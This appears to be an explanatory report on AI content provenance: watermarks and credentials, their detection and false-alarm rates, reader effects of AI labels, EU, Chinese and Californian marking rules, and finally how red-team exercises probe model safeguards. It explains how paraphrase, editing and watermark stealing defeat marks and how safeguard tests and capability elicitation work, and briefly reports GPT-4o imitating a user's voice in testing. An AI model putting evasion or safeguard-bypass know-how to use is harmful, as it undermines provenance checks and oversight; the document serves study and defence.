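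The user then posts the picture on a social network. If the network supports content credentials, it can verify the signature and label the post as AI-generated. If the network resizes the picture and strips the attached information, the flooded street looks the same to viewers, but only the watermark is left.

Next, a viewer takes a screenshot. The new file does not contain the manifest, even if the network had preserved it. The watermark will probably survive, since it is in the pixels, but OpenAI warns that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

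Finally, a journalist uploads the screenshot to OpenAI's verification page, which finds no manifest but detects SynthID. The journalist learns that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, but perhaps not which model did so or when. The watermark also doesn't show whether the tool generated the whole scene or edited a real photograph, which the lost manifest might have recorded. If the watermark had also been lost, the page would have reported no signal and given no conclusion about the picture's origin. Only a stored fingerprint or a log could then link the picture to OpenAI, and the page doesn't check either.

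### Adoption and public checking tools

OpenAI began attaching content credentials to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and opened a preview of the verification page. It announced these changes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 31 July it extended both the watermark and the page to audio. OpenAI relies on a competitor's watermark for images and audio, although it later built its own for text. It has discontinued its video generator, Sora. Its marks do not cover some older models that it is about to retire.

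Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to its announcement *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The announcement also lists the Korean company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as adopters of SynthID, and NVIDIA as a partner in marking video from its Cosmos models. Anthropic attaches content credentials to PNG, JPEG and other supported files that Claude creates, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. EU rules now call for two layers of marking, which gives companies another reason to combine methods.

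Camera makers instead use credentials to show that a photograph came from a camera. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras can sign pictures as they take them, and Meta plans to label such pictures on Instagram. C2PA has run a programme since June 2025 that tests whether products follow its standard and meet its security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

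Someone who wants to check a picture of unknown origin may have to try more than one public tool. OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's marks. Google's Gemini app checks images, video and audio for SynthID, and has begun to check content credentials also. People had used it to check for SynthID 50 million times by May 2026. Anthropic offers a free checker for Claude's credentials, and C2PA recommends a public website that displays credentials from any signer.

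Credential checks are easier to make public than watermark detectors, because checking a signature requires only the public key. Attackers can use a public watermark detector to test whether they have removed the mark, so Young and colleagues advise companies to add protections, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public. OpenAI limits how many files each organisation can check through its programming interface.

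## What a detected or missing mark shows

Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's verification page, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets the public test text. OpenAI grants researchers and expert organisations access to its text detector case by case, partly because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and a few other groups. Even people with access can make errors at each step between a detector's score and a conclusion about where the text came from.

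### How much editing a text watermark survives

OpenAI's detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages, at a false positive rate of 1%, applies to unedited text. Rijo reports that detection in OpenAI's tests was only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, reports from press coverage of the same announcement that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the rate from about 92% to about 66%. The passages in the synonym test were evidently longer than 200 tokens or easier to mark, so the fall to 17% may have started from 92% rather than 80%.

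The fall is steep because the detector recomputes its random numbers from the preceding tokens, so changing one word also spoils the test for the next few. An editor might replace a random quarter of the tokens in the earlier 200-token passage, which had 130 green tokens and a z of 4.24. If each test uses a token and the one before it, both must be unchanged for the test to work, which has a probability of 0.75², or 0.56. The surplus of green tokens then shrinks from 30 to about 17, and z falls to 2.4 on average. If each test uses the four tokens before it as well, all five must be unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 0.24. That leaves a surplus of about 7 and a z of 1.0.

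To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector must flag only passages with a z-score of at least 2.33. At that threshold it would catch about half of the edited passages in the first case and fewer than a tenth in the second, compared with 97% before editing.

SynthID-Text and textGrain both use four preceding tokens, but OpenAI's figures are somewhat better than this calculation predicts. Starting from a detection rate of 92%, the calculation gives 45% after a tenth of the tokens change and 7% after a quarter change, while OpenAI reports 66% and 17%. (With one preceding token, the calculation gives 76% and 41%.) One likely reason for the gap is that many words consist of several tokens, so replacing a word changes neighbouring tokens together. This spoils fewer tests than the same number of scattered changes.

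Using fewer preceding tokens would make the mark sturdier but would also bring back the bad keys, whose false positive rate is well above the stated one. When Dao and colleagues switched the green list and Aaronson's rule from one preceding token to four, the bad keys disappeared on ordinary web text but not on computer code. A developer therefore has to choose between a mark that breaks easily and a higher risk of flagging people who never used the model.

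A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it may still be detectable in an edited report when it would not be in an edited email. In the example with four preceding tokens, the passage would have to be about 18 times as long, or some 3,550 tokens, to make up for losing three-quarters of the signal.

A better detector could also catch more edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model an edited text as one in which only a fraction ε of the tokens still depend on the key. If the text has n tokens, and each has a chance Δ of differing from the model's first choice, textGrain stays detectable while εΔ is above roughly 1/√n. Aaronson's rule needs only ε²Δ above roughly 1/n. For 10,000 tokens and a Δ of 0.1, about 10% of tokens must still depend on the key for textGrain and about 3% for Aaronson's rule, but these figures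 are only orders of magnitude because the theorem leaves out constants. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that the detector in OpenAI's technical report, which adds up the scores, is not the best possible, because its miss rate falls more slowly than it could as edited texts get longer. They propose a replacement that uses the same scores, so OpenAI could in principle recover some edited passages without changing the mark.

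Paraphrase and translation damage a watermark more than scattered synonyms do, since they can change nearly every word. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) reports that detection accuracy drops sharply even under light paraphrasing. It proposes a hybrid called SynGuard, which ties part of the signal to the meaning of the text so that a synonym disturbs it less. Hamamoto cites a similar result from *Mark My Words*, a Berkeley benchmark. There, a paraphrase by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, removed the mark more than 60% of the time even from the best scheme tested. People paraphrase and translate for ordinary reasons, so many marks will be lost without anyone trying to hide anything.

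### How many flags are correct

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on both its false positive rate and how common marked text is among the passages checked, so a false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flags are correct. Suppose a university or platform tests 10,000 passages with a detector that finds 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

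| Marked passages among 10,000 | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1,000, edited | 17% | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 100, edited | 17% | 17 | 99 | 15% |

If 10% of the passages carry the mark, 90% of the detector's flags are correct, but if only 1% do, most of the same detector's flags are wrong. Editing the text makes the flags even less reliable because it removes correct flags and leaves the false ones.

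In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution guide, Srinivasan (2024) judges that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education or spam detection. At that rate, a student who hands in 40 essays over a degree, all written without AI, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because a watermarking key that happens to favour certain word pairs could repeatedly flag a student who habitually uses them.

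The table also assumes that the stated rate is the true one. The trained SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked code. At that rate, if the 10,000 passages were computer programs and a tenth of them were marked, it would produce more than 3,000 false flags and at most 1,000 correct ones. Thresholds also go out of date. Dao and colleagues set each key's threshold on web pages from one year and tested it on pages from later years. For several methods, the share of bad keys grew as the gap between the years widened, and it grew fastest for the trained SynthID-Text detector.

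Image watermarks have this problem too. Tree-Ring hides a watermark in an image generator's starting noise. When Dao and colleagues used its theoretical threshold, at most 4.8% of keys were bad on any of the image collections. When they instead set the threshold using ordinary photographs, the figure rose to 40.1% on the worst collection. Adjusting a detector to one kind of content can therefore make it less reliable on another.

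Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold for text, 0.0025%. At that threshold, a batch of 9,900 unmarked passages, as in the second row of the table, would produce a false flag about once in every four batches on average. But by a rough bell-curve estimate, a detector that finds 80% of marked 200-token passages at the usual threshold would find only about 19% at the strict one. For 400-token passages, the estimate is a drop from OpenAI's 95% to 47%.

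The right threshold depends on how a flag will be used. A platform that only wants to estimate how much AI text it hosts can tolerate many errors, because it can correct the total for them. A disciplinary panel judges individuals, so it needs the strict threshold, even though it will then miss most of the marked work.

### Whether a watermark could withstand every attack

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that no watermark design can be strong, assuming that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still good and can make small random changes that have a fair chance of keeping it good. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

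The intuition is that a prompt usually has a huge number of good answers, and the detector can count only a small part of them as marked without also flagging too much unmarked text. An attacker who can move from one good answer to another will therefore eventually reach one that the detector doesn't flag. Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing text watermarks with little loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves, since better models are also better judges of quality.

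The theorem concerns what an attacker can do with a reasonable amount of computing, but many people who pass off AI text as their own will not make any effort to remove a watermark. A weaker objection is that the theorem's assumptions may fail for some tasks. A strictly rhymed sonnet or a short program, perhaps, has few good versions, and small changes may not lead from one to another without spoiling the text on the way. Such texts also leave little room for a watermark, so this exception does not help much.

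Most defenders of watermarking accept the theorem and set a lower goal. Srinivasan thinks watermarking can realistically make evasion harder, so that most content from popular models stays identifiable, but expects watermarks to be "of limited use in high-stakes settings". Hamamoto compares the mark to a speed bump and notes that, according to Google's documentation, SynthID-Text is not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries.

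This is a fair answer to the theorem, which does not rule out a watermark that catches most careless copying. OpenAI's own figures are stronger evidence against the modest goal than the theorem is. If detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, a careful editor can defeat the mark without meaning to, and many people edit model output. The goal is realistic for text that people paste unchanged, and for images, whose marks survive ordinary handling much better.

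### Writing, editing and accusations

Even a correctly detected mark does not show who wrote the text. Anthropic says only that marked content "may have been generated or processed by Claude", because people also use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert existing material. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that writes a press release itself and asks Claude to tidy it up. The finished release could carry Claude's mark.

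The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the signal grows with the amount of text the tool rewrites. But the score doesn't show whether a model edited a text or wrote it. If a model writes the second half of a 400-token essay, that half might contain 30 more green tokens than chance would produce, which gives the whole essay a z of 3.0. An essay written entirely by the model, on a subject with fewer ways to phrase things, might have the same surplus spread over all 400 tokens, and so the same z. An essay that started with a larger surplus might also have this z if an editor's changes reduced the surplus to 30.

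Scoring each paragraph separately could show where the marked words are, but not whether the model invented a paragraph or translated it from the writer's own notes, since the model chose the words in both cases. OpenAI likewise warns that its watermark does not establish ownership or prove whether a person contributed.

Watermarks avoid one known source of unfairness. Dao and colleagues recall that earlier detectors, which judged text by its style, flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than essays by native speakers. A watermark detector looks for traces of a key, so it does not need to treat any style as suspicious. However, according to Hamamoto, OpenAI warned in 2024 that text watermarks could stigmatise non-native speakers who use a model as a writing aid. The detector would correctly flag their text as processed by AI, but readers could wrongly conclude that AI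 had written it.

People can forge watermarks. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) demonstrated this for several text watermarks. A mark alone therefore cannot prove that the accused person, or even the watermarking company's model, produced the text. Someone could forge a mark to discredit a writer, or to make hateful text look like the output of a particular company's model.

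The accused person has little chance to contest the result. ArentFox Schiff points out that only the company holding the secret key can run its test, and nobody can confirm the outcome independently. Claude's mark also can't show whether the accused person's account produced the text, because Anthropic puts nothing in it that identifies a user.

Hamamoto advises organisations never to decide a hiring, academic or legal matter on a detector's result alone. That seems right even apart from detection errors, because a fair accusation needs evidence about the disputed fact, which is usually whether the person did the work. Drafts, a document's edit history or a conversation about the content can provide direct evidence of this. A detected mark is at most a reason to ask for them. It carries more weight when the rule forbids any use of AI, even for proofreading, but it could still be a false flag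 or a forgery.

### When the detector finds nothing

A missing mark is even harder to interpret because it can have so many causes. Anthropic lists several for Claude. The text may come from a model that did not yet support marking, it may be very short, or someone may have edited it heavily or mixed it into other writing. Developers can also change sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. With some older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, any non-default setting can make the watermark unreliable.

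Much of the text that OpenAI's models produce never receives a mark. The company is introducing the textGrain watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Developers using its API can turn the watermark on for selected models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. The same prompt may therefore produce marked text in Paris and unmarked text in New York.

OpenAI notes that an image or audio file without a signal may still come from one of its models, for instance because the file is older than the marks or was exported in a way that does not support them.

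As with images, someone checking a text may have to try several companies' detectors, and Srinivasan points out that the right one may not be among them. Some systems, including many open-weight models, add no mark.

When a detector finds no watermark in a passage, the chance that the passage came from AI may fall only a little. Suppose that half of 10,000 passages come from AI, that half of those carry a mark the detector can recognise, and that it finds 80% of the marks with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 2,000 of the marked passages and clears the other 500, along with nearly all of the 2,500 unmarked AI passages and the 5,000 human ones. Nearly 38% of the cleared passages still come from AI, compared with 50% of all the passages tested. If people had edited the marked passages and detection fell to 17%, the figure would be 48%, and failing to find a mark would provide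 almost no information about whether a passage came from AI.

A missing mark is weak evidence of human authorship at best. It would be stronger only if nearly all AI systems marked their output and the marks reliably survived, and neither condition holds for text. Hamamoto notes that Google's open-source text detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" and "not watermarked". That helps with borderline scores, but "not watermarked" still includes all text from AI systems that use a different mark or none.

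### What labels do to readers

Most people will see a label that a platform adds to a post or article after finding a mark or content credential, not a detector's score. The usual hope is that these labels make people more careful with fakes. Experiments suggest that labels change how people react, but not in a way that distinguishes between false and true content.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated news headlines, some of which were labeled "AI-generated". The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false.

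Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect to participants' assumption that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the headline entirely, without human supervision. A watermark cannot show whether this was the case. A newspaper that uses a model to translate its reporters' work could therefore receive the same label as a site that publishes invented stories, and readers would tend to assume that an AI had produced both without supervision.

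Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a related problem for news organisations in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023). American participants trusted news less when a label attributed it to AI, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources largely offset the loss of trust. Readers apparently wanted to know what supported the story, and a label that only discloses how it was produced does not provide that information.

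Labeling a message as AI-generated may also do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

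This result only partly conflicts with the headline experiments. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, so a label can matter a good deal, whereas people can find an argument's reasons convincing whoever wrote them. If this explains the difference, labels would affect quick judgements in a news feed more than considered opinions. But the two teams also used different materials and wording, and survey answers about sharing are only a rough guide to what people do on a real platform.

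Labelling some content can also distort how people judge content without a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. Participants then judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than they would have if no headlines had carried warnings. They seemed to take the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clearer that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones.

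Those warnings were about falsehood, not AI, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels. If it does, labels based on watermarks would be especially prone to the effect, because so much AI content has no detectable mark. A convincing fake from a generator that adds no watermark would appear unlabelled beside labelled pictures from companies that follow the rules, and some viewers would trust it more as a result. Platforms could reduce the risk by stating on unlabelled posts that their origin is unknown, or by also labelling camera photographs that have valid credentials.

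## The rules that require marking, and how companies comply

Companies used to decide for themselves whether to mark AI content. China has required marking since September 2025, and the European Union and California since August 2026. Of these laws, the EU's AI Act has had the most effect on text, because it covers a chatbot's plain text as well as files. Anthropic and OpenAI present their text watermarks as a response to it.

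### Providers mark, deployers label

Article 50 of the Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and give people a way to detect the mark. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, as a newspaper or advertising agency might, and must visibly label deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

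The duties also apply to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there, and to systems under open-source licences. Private individuals have no duty under Article 50 to label deepfakes they make for fun, although other laws may forbid the deepfakes themselves.

Providers do not have to mark standard edits or changes that leave the substance of the input intact. The guidelines' examples include grammar correction, noise reduction, translation and colourising black-and-white photographs. Providers must mark summaries, paraphrases that change the style and meaning of a text, and photographs in which adding or removing a person changes what the picture conveys. The rule does not cover source code, including comments that form part of it, very short outputs such as captions, messages between machines, or a model's intermediate reasoning. Technical documents that stay inside a company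 can also be exempt, under strict conditions.

Companies mark more than the law requires. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported Claude models, including translations, which do not legally need a mark. A detector may therefore flag a text even when AI's contribution was only routine editing by the Commission's standard.

The guidelines interpret "deepfake" broadly, to cover a realistic image, recording or video of something that exists or plausibly could, if people would wrongly take it to be authentic or truthful. The maker's intentions are irrelevant. An AI image counts if it makes a product look better than it is, but a picture of an elephant driving a car does not. A film with a digitally rejuvenated actor still needs a disclosure, but its makers can place it where it does not spoil the film.

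The labelling duty is much narrower for text. It applies only to text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and only if nobody has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough, and a substantive AI rewrite after the editor has signed off cancels the exception. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human supervised the writing. The narrow duty partly addresses this problem, because readers will usually be right if publishers label only the text that the law requires them to label.

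The scheme is weakest at distribution. A social network that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer, so it can strip a content credential from a picture without breaching Article 50. The European Commission can only encourage it to preserve marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure.

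### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but it gave deployers no extra time for visible labels. Content generated before 2 August does not need to be marked retroactively. But unreviewed AI text on a matter of public interest needs a label if someone publishes it after that date, even if a model generated it earlier.

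The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could owe up to €150,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

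The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company that made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most of the others, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's new office began work on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and impose fines.

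The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December as planned. The same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to 凤凰网, some Chinese reports had wrongly said the 7% fine applied to missing marks. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell how strictly authorities would enforce the deadline.

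### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. Neither the article nor the guidelines give a minimum detection rate. Under the guidelines, a company may take costs into account and need not use experimental methods, but it must keep up as the accepted state of the art improves.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Six independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. It has separate sections for providers and deployers, and signing is voluntary.

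The provider section calls for two layers of marking, which in practice are signed information attached to the file and a watermark in the content. The guidelines would accept a single technique that met all four requirements, but no current technique comes close on its own. Plain text from a chat window has no file to hold signed information, so companies can mark it only with a watermark.

For text, the Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many emails and chat replies are shorter. Even at 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited passages on psychology, a subject that gives the model many choices of wording. The threshold is therefore close to the shortest length at which a text watermark is useful.

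Signatories also have to offer free detection tools, and by 2 February 2027 they are to have detectors that work across companies. Someone with a suspicious text could then run one check instead of trying each company's tool. However, 凤凰网 reported on 2 December 2026 that the common technical standards and the rules for interoperable detection were still unfinished.

A shared check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If it runs ten companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 9.6%. If each detector instead had the false positive rate of 0.0025% that Dao and colleagues recommend, the combined rate would be about 0.025%, but the detectors would miss many more marked texts. The companies will have to agree on how many errors to accept as well as on a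 file format.

The European Commission says that once it has judged a code adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories carry out its measures, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to test their marks.

### What companies marked before and after the duty

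Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), well before the duty applied. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of the systems and visible deepfake labels in 18%. Both figures are far below the 83.9% score that Wang and colleagues gave eight large companies for their marking commitment. The two studies measured different things, but the gap suggests that the large companies were not typical of the market. No comparable survey has yet shown how many of the 50 systems have since added the missing marks or labels.

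Anthropic has gone furthest in marking text. It signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems, and marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It promised to mark text from models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 as soon as they launch, and has been adding watermarks to older models. It now lists 19 models, all with text watermarks, though six of the older ones mark reliably only at default settings.

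OpenAI treats text marking in ChatGPT and Codex as a regional obligation and lets API developers choose whether to mark text. It marks images and audio everywhere. In early October 2026, Rijo reported that text marking in the EU would begin within weeks, ahead of the December deadline. OpenAI supports the Code and refers to its commitments under it in *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*.

OpenAI lets developers choose whether to use its watermark, but they may have legal obligations of their own. A company that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's model and sells it in the EU under its own name is itself a provider. The European Commission allows it to rely on the model developer's watermark, but it must still show that the result complies. If it leaves OpenAI's watermark off, it needs another way to comply. Anthropic tells its customers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products,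 even though their text already carries Claude's mark.

Google had less to change because it was using SynthID for text, images, video and audio before the duty began. Meta has published its TextSeal method, but that does not show that its products use it. Meta said in 2024 that it added visible markers, hidden watermarks and metadata to realistic images from its Meta AI assistant. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would attach content credentials to images from Bing. Text from Claude carries Anthropic's watermark when customers use it through Microsoft Foundry, but this does not cover text from Microsoft's other models.

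It is less clear how xAI and Mistral mark their output, particularly text. Large developers may therefore differ a good deal in how well they comply, and outsiders cannot easily measure this because a text watermark is invisible without the detector.

### Who may test a text

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their text detectors to selected users. Anthropic admits regulators, police, journalists, researchers, fact-checkers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and lets some businesses check their own Claude output for marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector portal to early testers in 2025, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

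An ordinary reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a letter therefore usually cannot check. This seems to conflict with the European Commission's guidelines, under which a provider must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content, at the moment they want to verify it. Anthropic says its restricted access to detection is consistent with the Code, and it plans to widen that access.

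Restricting access to detectors makes marks harder to remove and keeps an error-prone tool away from suspicious teachers and employers. But if few people can use the detectors, marking text does little to help the public recognise AI-generated text, which is the Commission's stated purpose for the rule. The case for restriction is weaker for images, because their marks are sturdier and the public can already check for them.

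### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public and put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep a log for at least six months.

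Chinese platforms have to look for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the post is AI-generated. If they find only the user's own declaration, they call the post possibly AI-generated, and if they find only other traces of AI, they call it suspected of being AI-generated. Separate labels are more honest than a single one because they show viewers how strong the evidence is.

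An October 2025 amendment (AB 853) moved the start date of California's SB 942 from January to 2 August 2026. The law covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and applies only to the images, video and audio they produce. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, offer users a visible label, and run a free public detection tool. Providers face a $5,000 penalty per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The amendment also extends the law to large platforms from January 2027 and to new cameras and other recording devices from January 2028.

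| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and unreviewed text of public interest | Providers label content that could mislead | Providers give users the option |
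| Platforms | The Commission encourages them to preserve marks | They must check for marks and label posts | From 2027 they must show information about origin and not knowingly strip it |

Rules for platforms matter most for images and video, because a platform can remove the credential that a provider attached. The EU's marking rules are weaker here than China's and will soon be weaker than California's, but the EU protects privacy more. The European Commission says that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content.

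California's law leaves text out, which helps explain why OpenAI can mark ChatGPT's text in Paris and leave it unmarked in Los Angeles.

### Whether marking without audits is symbolic

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argued in 2025 that watermarking risked becoming symbolic compliance, because companies could announce a watermark and take credit for it but had little reason to make it robust or let anyone test it. They called for technical standards, independent audits and enforcement.

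The EU now has enforcement powers and is working on standards, but it has no routine independent audit. Authorities may demand access to test a mark, but the European Commission expects to do so more often with companies that have not signed the Code. For signatories, supervision will focus on whether they have implemented the Code's measures. A company could pass such a check by adding both layers and offering a detector to the right organisations, even if its text watermark rarely survives editing.

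The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says the rules will help people recognise AI content more easily, which should reduce deception and manipulation. According to the guidelines, platforms can also use the marks to label content for their users. A study of text marking that the European Commission (2026) published in May calls existing techniques "promising", which does not mean they already meet the legal requirements. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) says the Code answers several open questions sensibly, but argues that detecting synthetic content raises different problems for scams, disinformation and content moderation.

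The best evidence for the Commission is that two of the largest developers changed their products, which a purely symbolic rule would not have made them do. By August 2024, OpenAI had reportedly had a text watermark ready for about a year without releasing it. It introduced one in October 2026 in response to the Act, and marks text by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Anthropic announced its own text watermark less than two weeks after Article 50 took effect.

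The critics are still right about the quality of the marks, at least for text. A law that requires only what is feasible cannot strengthen a weak technique, and the public mostly has to rely on companies for figures on how well it works. OpenAI published poor detection rates for its watermark, while Anthropic's article on its marks gives none. Independent researchers are eligible to use both companies' detectors, so they could test them on the same kinds of text, edited and unedited, and publish how often each one misses a mark or raises a false alarm. Authorities could then judge the marks by these results without waiting for a new law.

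## How a red-team exercise is run

Developers use red-teaming to look for harmful help from a model that watermarks cannot prevent. The term covers three activities: searching for harmful outputs, eliciting capabilities, and testing whether safeguards hold.

### Three activities under one name

Testers searching for harmful outputs get broad instructions and record whatever goes wrong. They can find problems that nobody had thought to measure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers found GPT-4o, a model that can speak, imitating the user's voice.

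Capability elicitation measures the most a model can do, so testers switch off the safeguards and help the model perform well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which the model tried to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In half of the runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. With this prompt, the average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16, so testers who left it out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better ways to get results.

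A safeguard test leaves the protections on and measures how hard they are to get past. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, while only vetted users get Mythos. When Fable's filters flag a hacking request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable's hacking skills would mostly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore measured those skills on Mythos with the safeguards off, and had testers attack the safeguards on Fable.

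CSET suggests that safeguard tests always include the same model without safeguards for comparison. Suppose attackers try 50 tasks and get no working exploits from the guarded model. If they get 40 from the unguarded version, the safeguards stopped the attackers. If they get only one, the model probably lacks the skill, and the test is weak evidence about the safeguards.

### Choosing the threat, the testers and their access

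Planners start from early test results, problems with previous models and the ways they expect people to use the new one. They turn these into a list of questions about specific risks, including who might cause the harm and who would suffer it. For cybersecurity, Ahmad and colleagues ask where the model changes the speed or cost of an attack, or the expertise it requires.

Testers can easily miss a threat that is not on the list. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers, given broad instructions and a few example topics, tried to make a chatbot behave badly. The researchers saw no requests for malicious code among the 38,961 attacks, although the models had been trained partly on code. Planners can also define the threat too narrowly by looking only at the model. CSET points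 out that how much a model helps a hacker depends partly on the network under attack.

The next step is to find testers whose skills match the threats. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias. Testers without the right knowledge may not recognise when an attack has worked. Some of the crowdworkers asked for bomb or methamphetamine instructions, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. Suitable experts become harder to find as models improve, and Ahmad and colleagues add that early access can give these experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

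Testers may need protection from what they read. Ganguli and colleagues warned the crowdworkers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. People who later reviewed the conversations could preview each one and skip it.

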